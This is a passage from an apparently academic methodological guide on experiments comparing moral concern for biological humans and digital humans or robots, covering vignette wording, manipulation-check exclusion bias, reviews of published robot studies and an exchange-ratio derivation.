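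Some philosophers hold a more careful version of that doubt. Ned Block has looked for biological processes below the level of computation that might matter to consciousness. If they do matter, a program could reproduce every computation in a brain and still leave out what makes it conscious. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on Block's paper, objects that he offers no mechanism, and adds that he admits such processes might turn out to be computational.

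The description also has to be detailed enough. "The program works like a human brain" might mean only that it stores memories and registers damage, which is true of much simpler machines. Researchers claim far more if they say that the program matches a brain neuron by neuron. McLaughlin and Rose doubt that a questionnaire can easily convey the idea of identical functional organisation, based on their experience teaching it to undergraduates. One way to make it vivid is to use a well-known thought experiment in which electronic parts replace a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. This raises the same doubt as a mind upload about whether the person survives.

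More detail can also make a being's mental capacities less believable. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, argues that understanding a system mechanistically makes it harder to think of it as having a mind. A paragraph about processors and memory addresses, meant to make the digital human's pain credible, might therefore make the digital human seem less capable of pain. A paragraph about sodium ions crossing cell membranes would probably have the same effect on how readers see the woman. It is sensible to explain both beings' mechanisms at the same length and in the same tone.

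An artificial being's purpose can also affect which mental capacities people think it has. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, found that people attributed more capacity for emotion, but no more capacity for thought, to robots with a social function than to robots with an economic one. If a digital human keeps lonely people company in one vignette and audits accounts in another, participants may attribute different capacities to it in each, even though the mechanisms are the same.

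### Equal feelings

In some experiments with digital humans, readers are told that the two beings feel the same, so they do not have to infer it. The wording still needs care, because people understand everyday words for experiences differently.

"Pain" is an example. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter describes a study he and Sytsma did on how people think about soldiers who are badly injured in battle but feel no pain until it is over. Of the participants, 70.2 per cent said that during the fighting an injured soldier has pain but does not feel it, and the rest said that he has no pain. Most people seem able to think of pain as something located in the body, whether or not anyone feels it. Later studies suggest that answers depend heavily on context.

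Describing a digital human as "in pain" could mislead such readers in either direction. They may accept that her burned hand has pain, meaning damage that her system registers, but deny that she feels any. Or they may reason that she has no flesh to injure and so cannot really have pain, whatever she feels. In another study that Reuter reports, 65 per cent of participants thought a woman could merely hallucinate a pain in her ankle. "It hurts her" is safer than "she has pain" because it refers to the experience. "Conscious" is riskier than either because, as Reuter points out, it is mainly an academic word and in ordinary use often means awake.

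Even small changes in wording can shift the answers. In a study by Fiala, Arico and Nichols that Sytsma discusses, participants read a list of statements and ticked every one they agreed with. 28 per cent ticked that Jimmy the robot "saw green", and only 57 per cent ticked it for Timmy, a normal human who had done the same task with coloured boxes. Timmy could obviously see, so something about the question was discouraging people from ticking the statement. Sytsma repeated the study with a blue box and got 42 per cent for the robot and 67.5 per cent for the human. When he changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half ticked it for the robot.

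A researcher can use the same comparison to test a draft. If participants don't fully credit the woman with the stated capacity, the sentence is faulty and will understate the digital human's capacity too.

*Zombie Intuitions* reports that people judge the same imaginary being differently when the text calls it a "zombie" than when it calls it a "duplicate", and attributes this to stereotypes that keep influencing readers after the context has ruled them out. "Simulation" may have a similar effect. A flight simulator does not fly, so "simulated pain" sounds like pain that nobody feels. The text should say "pain" for both beings and use the same pronoun for both, since calling one "she" and the other "it" implies that only one of them is a person.

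### Equal capacities, unequal stakes

Two beings can have the same capacities and still have very different amounts at stake. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, illustrate this with two men in a doctor's care. Bob has a severed artery and is in agony, while Jeff has a paper cut. Other things being equal, the doctor should treat Bob, and nobody would see that as prejudice against Jeff. They then replace Bob with Fob, a virtual human with a severed virtual artery who otherwise differs from Jeff only in running on silicon. If Fob can suffer, he has more at stake than Jeff.

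They describe a being's capacity for welfare as a range from its worst possible state to its best. Suppose that an elephant's range runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10 per cent as badly off as it could be and the ant is 50 per cent as badly off as it could be, their welfare is:

elephant: 0.10 × (−0.9) = −0.09

ant: 0.50 × (−0.009) = −0.0045

The elephant is 20 times worse off than the ant, although the ant is much closer to its own limit. Describing pain only relative to each being's own limit is therefore ambiguous in a vignette. If the woman and the digital human both rate their pain at 8 out of 10, a participant may assume that the digital human's 10 is a milder experience than the woman's. The vignette has to give both beings the same range of pain as well as the same rating, or compare the two pains directly.

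How bad a pain is depends on both its intensity and how long it lasts for the one who feels it. A computer might run a mind faster than a brain does. If the digital human's experience runs at 100 times normal speed, ten minutes by the clock contain 1,000 minutes of pain, or nearly 17 hours. A participant who then calls the two burns equally important may look impartial, but she is giving each minute of pain the digital human experiences a hundredth of the weight she gives a minute of the biological human's pain.

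When the harm is death, lifespan matters most. Fischer and Sebo mention longevity as one rough guide for a firefighter who can save only one being. In a hypothetical case, a woman and a digital human are both about to die. The woman would otherwise have lived another 40 years, and the digital human another 400. The digital human's expected loss depends on whether anyone can restore her from last night's backup.

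| Chance that the backup works | Digital human's expected loss | Compared with the woman's 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 400 years | Ten times as much |
| 90 per cent | About 40 years (0.1 × 400) | About the same |
| Certain | One day | Almost nothing |

The table values every year equally and counts the restored copy as the same individual, which some participants would dispute. But it shows that unequal stakes can distort a result in either direction. A forgotten backup makes an impartial participant look biased against digital humans, while a long lifespan or a fast processor can make a biased participant look impartial.

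Participants may also disagree about what welfare is. Fischer and Sebo list theories that define it as experiences, satisfied desires, life processes such as survival and flourishing, or a set of objective goods. Someone who holds the life-process view may think that a digital human has less to lose than the woman even if both feel the same pain. Fischer and Sebo also take seriously the possibility that experiences in silicon and in living tissue differ so much in kind that their intensity can't be compared, even in principle. For a participant who believes this, "exactly as much" has no clear meaning. No wording will persuade everyone, but a vignette about a short pain with no consequences raises fewer of these disputes than one about death.

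### A model vignette

The text below compares a woman with a digital human. It uses a headache instead of a burn because a burn damages skin, which a digital human lacks, and may leave a scar that an engineer could erase from the digital human's hand but not from the woman's. A headache hurts without a visible wound and can end without a trace. The text gives the same assurances about copies, ownership and time for both beings, so that neither seems to need special explanation.

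> Maria and Elena are two adults. Maria has a living brain, in which neurons send signals to one another. Elena is a digital human, whose brain and body exist in full detail inside a computer. The parts of her brain send one another the same signals in the same pattern. Maria and Elena think, remember and make plans equally well. They feel pleasure and pain equally strongly, and a minute seems equally long to each of them. Nobody owns either of them or decides what they do. Neither has a copy or a backup, and each has about 40 years left to live. Both now have a severe headache, and the two headaches hurt exactly the same amount. Without help, each headache will last one more hour and have no later effects. Neither headache affects anyone else. You can end one of the headaches now, but not both, without any effort or loss to yourself.

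## Checking whether participants believe the description

An acceptance check is a question that tests whether participants believe the stated capacities, not only whether they remember them. Someone can read that Elena, a computer, has a headache that hurts exactly as much as Maria's, repeat this correctly a minute later, and still think that no computer has ever had a headache. Researchers often ask only the easier question of whether participants remember the description.

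| What the question tests | Sample question about the model vignette |
|---|---|
| Memory | According to the text, which headache hurts more, or do both hurt the same? |
| Possibility | Could a digital human like Elena ever exist and feel pain? |
| Belief | In the situation you imagined when you made your choice, how much did Elena's headache hurt, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as a headache can)? |

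Only the belief question checks whether participants accept the description. They should answer it for Maria as well, because a participant who rates every severe headache at 80 doesn't doubt Elena's more than anyone else's.

### Remembering without believing

The three kinds of question produced very different answers in an experiment about free will. *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, by Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, described worlds in which the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In one story, a supercomputer whose predictions are always correct works out, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on a certain day. Other participants read about a robot instead of Jeremy, or about a universe that keeps restarting and always unfolds in the same way.

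Nearly everyone (93 per cent) agreed with a sentence that restated the set-up, and the team excluded those who did not. But 66 per cent thought the scenario was impossible. The instructions then told participants to imagine it anyway and estimate the chance that the prediction would turn out wrong, which the text implied was zero. Half gave a higher number when the story was about a particular act, and 64 per cent did when it was about someone's behaviour in general. Some of these people may only have been careless with the slider, since the team counted any answer above zero, even 1 out of 100, but the first question, which tested memory, still missed a great deal of disbelief.

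Participants departed from the text more often when the story was about a person than a robot, presumably because they already believed that people can always choose differently. For Maria and Elena, the relevant prior belief is about computers, so most errors should be about Elena.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues distinguish importing, in which readers add details that are consistent with a story, from intruding, in which readers' own assumptions lead them to misrepresent it. A participant who pictures Elena as young is importing. One who thinks her headache is painless, or that an engineer has a copy of her, is intruding, because the vignette rules out both. A question about pain will detect only the belief that the headache is painless, so a careful researcher also asks what participants believed about copies and ownership.

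Intrusion is also common in moral dilemmas. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues report seven studies with 968 participants, who relied on their own sense of what would happen even when the text explicitly stated an action's outcome.

Asking participants whether a being is possible also can't replace asking whether they believe its description. In the Kymoto studies, 78 and 74 per cent of participants thought the robot doubles were possible, yet they credited the robots with far less sensation than their living originals. Conversely, readers who think ghosts are impossible can follow a ghost story without trouble.

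The wording of the belief question matters for the same reason. A participant who fully accepted the story may still answer no to "Do you believe that digital humans can feel pain?", because that question is about the real world. The sample question is about the situation she imagined, which avoids this problem.

Her answer can still be ambiguous. If she puts Elena's pain at 40 out of 100, she may mean that Elena certainly has a mild headache, or that there is a 40 per cent chance of a very bad one. A researcher can separate these by asking how likely it is that Elena feels anything, and how much her headache hurts if she does. Someone who answers 50 per cent and 80 points expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 points of pain. People may not combine chance and severity this way when making moral judgments, so the researcher should keep both answers as well as their product.

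### What people already believe about AI minds

Participants already have opinions about the machines they know before they read about Elena. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) measured these opinions in 975 US residents. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 entities, drawn at random from a list of 26. Fourteen on the list were AI systems, including ChatGPT, the voice assistant Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The others ranged from a rock to an adult human. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how capable each entity was of experiencing pain and pleasure, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

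Adult humans scored 96.93 and the Roomba 4.86. ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's. Jennie, a robot puppy made to comfort people, scored highest among the AIs at 16.87, still far below an ant. People disagree more than these averages show. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey by Anthis and others in which 10 per cent of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient, and 20 per cent believed that at least one existing AI was.

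The descriptions covered real products and did not mention feelings, so low scores did not contradict the text. But the scores show how much a vignette has to change people's beliefs. Most participants start out thinking machines are about as capable of feeling as rocks, and one sentence about Elena's headache has to convince them that she is as capable of feeling as a living woman.

Participants in the same study also rated how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserved. Among the AIs, each extra point for pain and pleasure was associated with 0.43 extra points on this moral scale, when perceived ability to plan and act was the same. As a rough estimate, if a participant credited Elena with Jennie's capacity (about 17) instead of a human's (about 97), and the same slope held over that whole range, the participant's doubt would lower their moral concern for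 Elena by 0.43 × 80, or about 34 points. The slope is only a correlation and comes mostly from low ratings, so it may not hold that far. Even so, doubt alone could plausibly produce a large total gap.

### Why dropping disbelievers can distort the result

Excluding everyone who fails an acceptance check and comparing the rest can produce a false result if each participant reads about only one of the two beings. Almost everybody believes that Maria's head hurts, so nearly all the disbelievers will be among the people who read about Elena. After they are excluded, the people rating Maria are still a cross-section of the public, but the people rating Elena are an unusual group.

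In an invented example, the half of the public that is generous with moral concern believes that Elena is in pain, and the half that is sparing with it does not.

| Invented average ratings | Maria | Elena | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous half | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Sparing half | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Everyone who passes the check | 75 | 80 | −5 |

Both halves of the public, those who would believe in Elena's pain and those who wouldn't, care more about Maria, the woman, than about Elena, the digital human. After the exclusions, though, people seem to care slightly more about Elena. The researcher can't calculate the correct gap for believers, which is 10 points in Maria's favour, because the data on Maria don't show which of her raters would have believed in Elena's pain.

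Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, confirmed that 59 articles and 36 dissertations had excluded people who failed a check of this kind. They also prove that this practice can bias the results even when the failure rate is the same in both groups. For example, an experiment could have two versions, A and B, that have no effect on whether anyone answers 0 or 1. One third of participants always answer 1 and pass the check only after version B. Another third always answer 0 and pass only after version A. The rest always answer 0 and pass after either version. One third of each group fails, but among those who pass, the average answer is 0 for version A and 0.5 for version B.

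Aronow and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated a survey about nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Two versions of the story had almost the same failure rate, 6.4 and 7.5 per cent, but women made up 24.9 per cent of those who failed after one version and 63.7 per cent of those who failed after the other.

The closest parallel to a substrate study is an experiment reported in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022). Participants read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then had to say which of the two it had described. Their answers reflected what they already thought about the economy, so excluding those who answered wrongly mixed the effect of the story with the effect of their prior opinions. A question about Elena's pain would sort people by their prior opinions even more directly, because the answer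 is itself an opinion.

One remedy is to have every participant judge both beings. Excluding a person then removes her ratings of both Maria and Elena, and in the invented example the researcher would correctly find a 10-point gap among believers. Caviola and colleagues used a design like this in *Humans first*, and their exclusions did not change the pattern. Results from this design still apply only to believers. If people who care little about digital humans are also more likely to doubt that digital humans feel pain, the exclusions remove the participants with the largest penalties.

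When participants judge only one being, the researcher can calculate limits for the gap among believers. In the example, half of the people who read about Elena pass the check, so half of the people who read about Maria would have passed it too. At the extremes, these could be the half who gave Maria the lowest ratings (an average of 60) or the half who gave her the highest (90). Believers rate Elena at 80, so their gap lies between 60 − 80 = −20 and 90 − 80 = 10. That range includes the correct answer, but also no preference and a preference for the digital human. Aronow and colleagues warn that researchers can learn little from such limits when many people fail the check, and many people will fail it when the being is a digital human.

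Checks before the vignette avoid the problem, because the being it describes cannot affect who passes. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, propose giving everyone the same practice vignette, followed by factual questions. These questions identify careless readers but not sceptical ones. A researcher could also ask beforehand whether a computer could ever feel pain, and later compare the gap among people who said yes with the gap among those who said no. However, asking that question might make participants more suspicious of Elena, and someone who says yes may still not believe that she has a headache.

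Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, offer a statistical method that allows for mistakes in the checks. With three separate checks, researchers can estimate how many people absorbed a text and its average effect on them. Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an experiment that taught people to recognise false news. About 82 per cent of participants passed any given one of the three questions, but only 66 per cent passed all three. Using the method, they estimated that more than 66 per cent had absorbed the lesson, so requiring a perfect score had evidently excluded people who understood.

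The method requires the errors in the three checks to be unrelated after the researcher accounts for participants' true state and background. That is a reasonable hope for questions about different facts, but it is less likely to be true of three questions about Elena's pain, since someone who wants to defend a low moral rating may understate her pain in all three answers.

Nakamura and Imai also assume that people whom neither version convinces respond to both versions alike, on average. This assumption suits a study in which everyone reads about Elena but only some read that she feels pain, because someone who would never believe that statement has little reason to respond to it. It doesn't help much in comparing Maria with Elena, because most doubters believe that Maria feels pain but not that Elena does, and they will treat the two differently for that reason.

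For most substrate studies, it is best to keep all participants in the main analysis and use the acceptance check to measure how much they doubt that the being has the stated capacities.

### Six experiments with humanlike robots

De Freitas and colleagues measured what people believe about robots that look and behave exactly like humans. They argue that people deny such robots humanlike capabilities when it suits them, rather than assessing them rationally. Their evidence comes from six experiments. In Study 1, which used the relabelled photographs, average comfort on a scale from 0 to 10 was 7.01 with the supposed human, 5.67 with the supposed advanced robot and 4.30 with today's robots.

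In Study 2, 301 participants imagined shopping at a pharmacy. One group saw a photograph of a woman and read that she worked there. Another group saw the same photograph but read that it showed an advanced humanoid robot. The rest saw Erica, a real robot that clearly looks like a robot. All participants rated how comfortable they would be as customers and how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul.

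| Average rating from 0 to 10 | Woman | Same picture, called a robot | Erica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and soul | 8.60 | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| Comfort as a customer | 9.11 | 5.35 | 3.92 |

The label alone lowered the rating of the woman's mind by almost seven points. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants what they found suspicious, and excluding the five who didn't believe that the woman was a robot didn't change the results. But this checked only whether participants believed the label, because the text gave the robots no inner life to accept or reject. It described only their ability to help customers, answer questions and work at the till.

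Study 3 described the robot more fully. Its 201 participants read about a health shop employee who was either a human or a robot from the near future that would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". The description added that such robots would look and move like people, pass as human in long conversations and do everything that human employees can do at work. Participants still gave the robot an average of 1.72 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, against 7.01 for the human. They also expected worse service from the robot (5.27 against 6.83).

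When the team controlled statistically for ratings of how biological the employee seemed and how much of a mind it had, the difference in expected service shrank from 1.56 points to 0.19 (p = .706). How biological a being seems is very nearly its substrate, so controlling for that rating removes the influence of biology, and the result can't show that substrate makes no difference once people agree about the mind. This kind of analysis also can't establish which rating caused which.

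Participants in Study 3 also rated the human oddly low, giving her an average of only 7.62 out of 10 for being a living organism and a biological being. Some of them may have misunderstood the question, read carelessly or suspected a trick. Whatever the reason, a rating below 10 for the robot does not measure only doubt about robots.

Study 4 was designed to change participants' beliefs, not only measure them. Two hundred participants watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then wrote why the argument was probably right. Those who saw the favourable video rated their belief that robots could eventually be conscious at 6.36 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.02 for the others. They also felt more comfortable with Erica as a shop worker (5.11 against 3.88) and as a restaurant worker (5.19 against 3.71), and were more interested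 in her as a companion (3.50 against 1.87). Half of the favourable-video group directed a $1 donation to an organisation that favours humanlike robots, compared with 40 per cent of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .201).

This is the best evidence in the series that beliefs about minds affect how people respond to robots, because participants were randomly assigned to the videos. Without a group that saw neither, it's unclear whether one video raised belief or the other lowered it. Writing in support of the professor may also have encouraged participants to report more agreement than they felt.

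For Study 5, the team recruited 900 people and analysed complete answers from 610. Two days before the main survey, participants answered questions about their attitudes to robots, such as whether robots will always count for less than humans morally. In the main survey, one group rated a human shop employee and another rated a perfectly humanlike robot. A third group rated an employee they took for a human, then learned she was a robot and rated her again. Expected service averaged 6.44 for the human, 5.67 for the robot and 5.53 for the robot first taken for a human. A good first impression thus gave the robot no lasting advantage, although annoyance at the deception may have lowered some ratings.

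Only participants with more negative attitudes to robots, about 65 per cent of the sample, rated the openly described robot clearly below the human. This is consistent with a bias against robots, but people may hold such attitudes partly because they think robots feel nothing. Participants also found the robot about as easy to imagine as the human (7.71 against 7.86). This doesn't show that they accepted the description, since people can easily imagine a robot that looks like a woman without imagining that it has experiences.

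Study 6 examined moral concern. All participants read about a robot that was "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally" and watched an AI-generated video in which it introduced itself. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the robots' parts wear out, as human bodies do, until the robots die. The rest read that people send the robots into radioactive mines, where damage kills them early.

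| Average rating from 0 to 100 | No further information | Natural wear | Hazardous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to comprehend harm | 47.21 | 48.58 | 40.05 |
| Moral concern | 51.14 | 49.49 | 35.32 |

The team recruited 600 people but excluded 81 who failed a check on which version they had read. Because this check came after the ratings, the exclusions could have altered the comparison in the way Aronow and colleagues describe.

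### Do people deny robots minds because it suits them?

The low ratings in Studies 2 and 3 could reflect bias, but they do not contradict the vignettes, both of which described humanlike behaviour and never stated that the robot was conscious. The phrase "indistinguishable in every way" comes closest, but the sentences after it explained it in terms of looks, movement, conversation and work. A reader could accept every word and conclude that the robot was a flawless imitation. She could also believe that only living things have souls, for religious reasons unrelated to the convenience of using robots.

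De Freitas and colleagues expected people to deny robots mainly "intangible" qualities, which are difficult to observe or verify. They first asked 98 people to rate how tangible eight qualities were, and consciousness, a soul and empathy were among those rated intangible. Someone looking for an excuse would find such qualities convenient to deny, because nobody can prove her wrong. An honest doubter would also deny them, because behaviour is good evidence that a robot can hold a conversation but much weaker evidence that it has a soul.

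The very low ratings count in the team's favour. Someone who was unsure whether a perfect imitation of a human could be conscious might choose a number near the middle of the scale, but the averages were below 2. However, Ladak and colleagues found ratings almost as low for chatbots and robots that nobody in the study was exploiting. People normally seem to start out firmly disbelieving in machine minds, without any special motive. The videos in Study 4 also shifted that belief by about three points out of ten, so many participants were open to argument.

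| Study | What the text said about the robot's mind | Main outcome | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Comfort | Yes |
| 2 | Nothing | Comfort, perceived mind | Yes |
| 3 | Indistinguishable "in every way", explained through behaviour | Expected service, perceived mind | Yes |
| 4 | Arguments for or against conscious robots | Comfort, donation | No |
| 5 | Much the same as in Study 3 | Expected service | Yes |
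| 6 | "Mentally" indistinguishable from humans | Comprehension of harm, moral concern | No |

None of the six studies combined a statement that a robot had feelings with a measure of moral concern for it and a comparison with a human. Study 6 included the right kind of moral question but compared robots only with other robots, so it can't show even an overall gap between biological and artificial beings.

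Participants rated a robot's ability to understand harm about seven points lower when its owners sent it to a deadly mine, although that ability does not depend on where the robot is sent. Mentioning death did not cause the drop, because ratings did not fall for robots that wore out naturally. De Freitas and colleagues compare this with research on meat, citing a study in which people judged kangaroos less capable of suffering when the text classed them as food animals. By analogy, people may downgrade a robot's mind to feel better about its death.

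Participants may also have had an innocent reason to infer a simpler mind from the job. Engineers design robots, and a company that needed workers for a radioactive mine would have good reason not to give them a fear of dying. Wang and Krumhuber's participants similarly credited robots with more or less emotion depending on their function. This explanation doesn't work as well for kangaroos, which nobody designs. The robots in the other two groups had no stated job, so the study can't separate the effect of a dangerous job from the effect of having any job. The team also didn't measure whether participants felt uncomfortable about the mines.

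Denial of mind also explains only part of the fall in moral concern. Concern was 15.8 points lower for the mine robots than for robots about which participants were told nothing further. The team attributes 4.17 of these points, about a quarter, to participants seeing the mine robots as less able to comprehend harm. Participants may have thought the work justified because it spares human miners, even if they didn't think the robots had less of a mind.

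Study 6 therefore shows that how people use a robot can change what others believe about its mind, and motivated denial is one plausible reason. It doesn't show that the same motive produced the near-zero ratings in the pharmacy and the health shop. Even if that motive did produce them, the ratings would be evidence of capacity doubt rather than a pure substrate penalty, though people may have bad motives for the doubt.

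A better test of motive would give every robot the same dangerous job and vary only who benefits. If participants rated the robots' minds lower when the mine supplied the participants' own electricity than when it supplied a distant country's, the robots' design could not explain the difference. Adding human miners would show whether participants also rate human minds lower when they themselves benefit from the dangerous work.

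## Choosing the judgment or sacrifice to measure

After a participant reads about Maria and Elena, a researcher can ask her to rate how wrong it would be to ignore Elena's headache, to choose whose headache to stop, or to give money to a charity for digital minds. Her answers may look inconsistent if, for example, she calls it very wrong to ignore either headache, stops Maria's every time, and gives the charity nothing because she thinks no digital mind exists yet. A researcher who asked only for ratings would find no gap between Maria and Elena, while one who asked only for a choice would find that she always puts the biological being first.

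| Measure | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrongness | How strongly a participant condemns the harm | Both beings can get the top score |
| Legal protection | What a participant wants the law to do | People also protect rivers and companies |
| Forced rescue choice | Which being comes first | A tiny preference looks like an absolute one |
| Exchange ratio | How large the preference is | It mixes doubt, moral weight and attitude to risk |
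| Donation | Whether a participant will give something up | It depends on what she thinks of the charity |
| Paid choice | Whether she will spare a being at a cost to herself | She may only want to avoid an unpleasant scene |

### Ratings and legal protection

Ratings are easy to collect and can register small differences. Some researchers have used sliders to ask how wrong it is to harm digital humans or chimpanzees. But participants who rate each being separately never have to sacrifice one for another. Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, preferred dilemmas partly because separate ratings let people assign high moral worth to everything. If a participant rates both Maria and Elena 100 out of 100, the ratings can't show which of them the participant would help first.

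The researcher also has to decide what counts as moral concern. Pauketat and Anthis analysed eight measures of moral consideration for AIs and found three underlying dimensions, which they called mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. Mind perception is a belief about what an AI can think or feel, so in a substrate study it belongs with the measures of believed capacity. If a researcher averages it with the other two, a participant who doubts that Elena feels anything will seem to care less about her for that reason alone.

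Describing a being's mind differently does change people's ratings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments in which describing an AI as sentient changed people's reactions more than describing it as autonomous did. According to the review of earlier research in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people give more moral consideration to AIs with subjective experience than to AIs in general, but the increase is smaller than one might expect. Disbelief or a substrate penalty could explain the small increase.

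Surveys about the law measure what people want society to do. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 US adults how much the law should protect the welfare of nine groups, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as possible). One group was sentient AI, which participants were asked to assume existed and could feel pleasure and pain. Participants also judged whether each group included at least some legal persons and whether it should have the right to sue in at least some cases.

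| Group | Desired protection | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 93.65 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.80 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-human animals | 73.00 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Sentient AI | 49.95 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.05 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Sentient AI scored almost 44 points below humans living in the country. This is not a total gap, because participants were told that the AI had feelings but nothing about its intelligence, memories or plans. Another reason for caution is that people evidently have reasons for legal protection besides concern for a thing's own interests. Participants wanted the law to protect the environment more than animals, even though a river feels nothing, and they were more willing to let corporations sue than to let animals sue.

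People can also support a group less than other groups and still want the law to protect it more. Participants thought the law currently protected sentient AI at a level of 23.78, about half the level they wanted.

Support also depends on the right in question. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 38 per cent of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports opposition to treating artificial beings cruelly, some support for a right to upkeep (such as energy and software updates), and very little support for political rights such as voting. Someone can oppose votes for digital humans without thinking that they count for less, because a digital human who could make a million copies of herself before election day would be a problem for any democracy.

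### Choosing one being over another

If participants can stop only one headache, they have to rank the two beings, even if they value both highly. Their choice doesn't show how much more they value one than the other. Someone who values Elena at 99 per cent of Maria always chooses Maria, as does someone who thinks Elena is worth nothing. If everyone in a sample held the 99 per cent view, they would all choose Maria, and the result would look like contempt for digital humans.

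The share of people who choose Maria therefore measures how common the preference is, not how strong. If participants can call the two choices equal, impartial people don't have to pick at random, but the person at 99 per cent has a preference and will still report it.

Wilks and Caviola dealt with this by varying the numbers. They asked adults and children aged 5 to 9 which of two sinking boats they would save, and allowed them to say they couldn't decide. In some dilemmas, one boat carried a single person and the other carried one, two, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. A participant who saves the person over one dog, but saves two dogs over the person, values a dog at between half a person and a whole one. Almost all adults saved one person over 100 dogs, whereas 71 per cent of children saved the dogs.

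In a second study, they asked what "Mr. X", a character who always does the right thing, would do. This helps separate moral judgment from personal preference, since someone may want to save the human without thinking that everyone ought to. Children again favoured humans less than adults did. A substrate study could use the same question to find out whether participants think it is right to help Maria first or simply prefer to.

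In an influential early experiment with robots, published in 2019, the psychologist Sari Nijssen and colleagues measured willingness to sacrifice rather than to rescue. Their dilemmas let participants save a group of injured people by sacrificing one individual, who was a human, a humanlike robot or an obviously mechanical robot. According to Radboud University's press release, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot if the story presented it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions. *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), from LMU, the Munich university that took part, adds that many were ready to sacrifice the injured people instead. The review *Feeling with a robot* notes that a humanlike description made participants less willing to sacrifice the individual, whatever the individual looked like.

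So a story about a robot's feelings can change even a life-or-death choice, but it is much harder to infer how much participants valued the robot, because people may refuse a sacrifice on the principle that one shouldn't actively destroy things. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, 603 Americans judged whether it was permissible to kill or destroy 10 entities to save 100 of the same kind. Their average ratings were 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for dogs and pigs, and 5.83 for paintings and chairs, with higher numbers meaning more permissible. Participants seemed slightly reluctant to destroy even the paintings and chairs, so a little reluctance to sacrifice a robot is weak evidence of moral concern for it.

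The humanising stories in Nijssen's dilemmas also gave the robot an advantage, because they gave it a personality while the injured people remained anonymous. *Sacrificing the One for the Many* describes a similar experiment that included a dog, which is useful because a dog is biological without being human. But for comparing substrates, a rescue is better than a sacrifice because participants can know both beings equally well and can help either without harming anyone.

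Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, argues that current legal systems put human life first and that someone who hesitates to sacrifice a robot to save a human could be committing a crime. Participants who save the human in a life-or-death choice may therefore only be doing what they think the law requires. Few people would have this concern in a choice with lower stakes, such as whose headache to stop.

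Forced choices can also test many features at once. The 2024 experiment on 11 features of artificial beings, mentioned earlier, used a conjoint design, a method that market researchers developed to learn which features of a product matter to buyers. In each of 13 rounds, participants saw two artificial beings side by side and chose the one that it would be more wrong to harm. Each person saw only seven of the 11 features.

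Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to choose a being if it expressed emotions "to a great extent" than if it expressed none. Acting on moral judgments to a great extent added 23.7 points, a human-like body 15.9 and a high degree of autonomy 10.6. The researchers described behaviour rather than feelings because some people think that AIs can't have feelings. This kept the descriptions believable but left the beings with no stated capacity for pain or pleasure.

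No pair included a biological being, so the experiment shows why people might care about one AI more than another, but not whether they care less about AIs than about living things. A researcher could test this by adding substrate and length of pain as features. If being digital made participants 20 percentage points less likely to help someone, and each extra hour of pain made them 10 points more likely to help, being digital would matter as much to them as two extra hours of pain.

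### Deriving the exchange ratio

The exchange ratio measures the preference as the number of digital humans at which a participant is indifferent between helping all of them and helping one woman.

Let the value of stopping Maria's headache be 1. Let p be the participant's credence that digital humans feel anything, which is a probability from 0 to 1 and has nothing to do with the p in a significance test. Let w be the weight she gives each digital human if they do feel. With w = 1, Elena's pain counts as much as Maria's, and with w = 0.5 it counts half as much. If digital humans feel nothing, helping them is worth nothing. The expected value of helping N of them is therefore:

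p × (N × w) + (1 − p) × 0 = N × p × w

The participant is indifferent when this equals 1, the value of helping Maria:

N × p × w = 1, so N = 1 / (p × w)

Very different people can arrive at the same ratio.

| Credence that digital humans feel (p) | Weight if they do (w) | Exchange ratio (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

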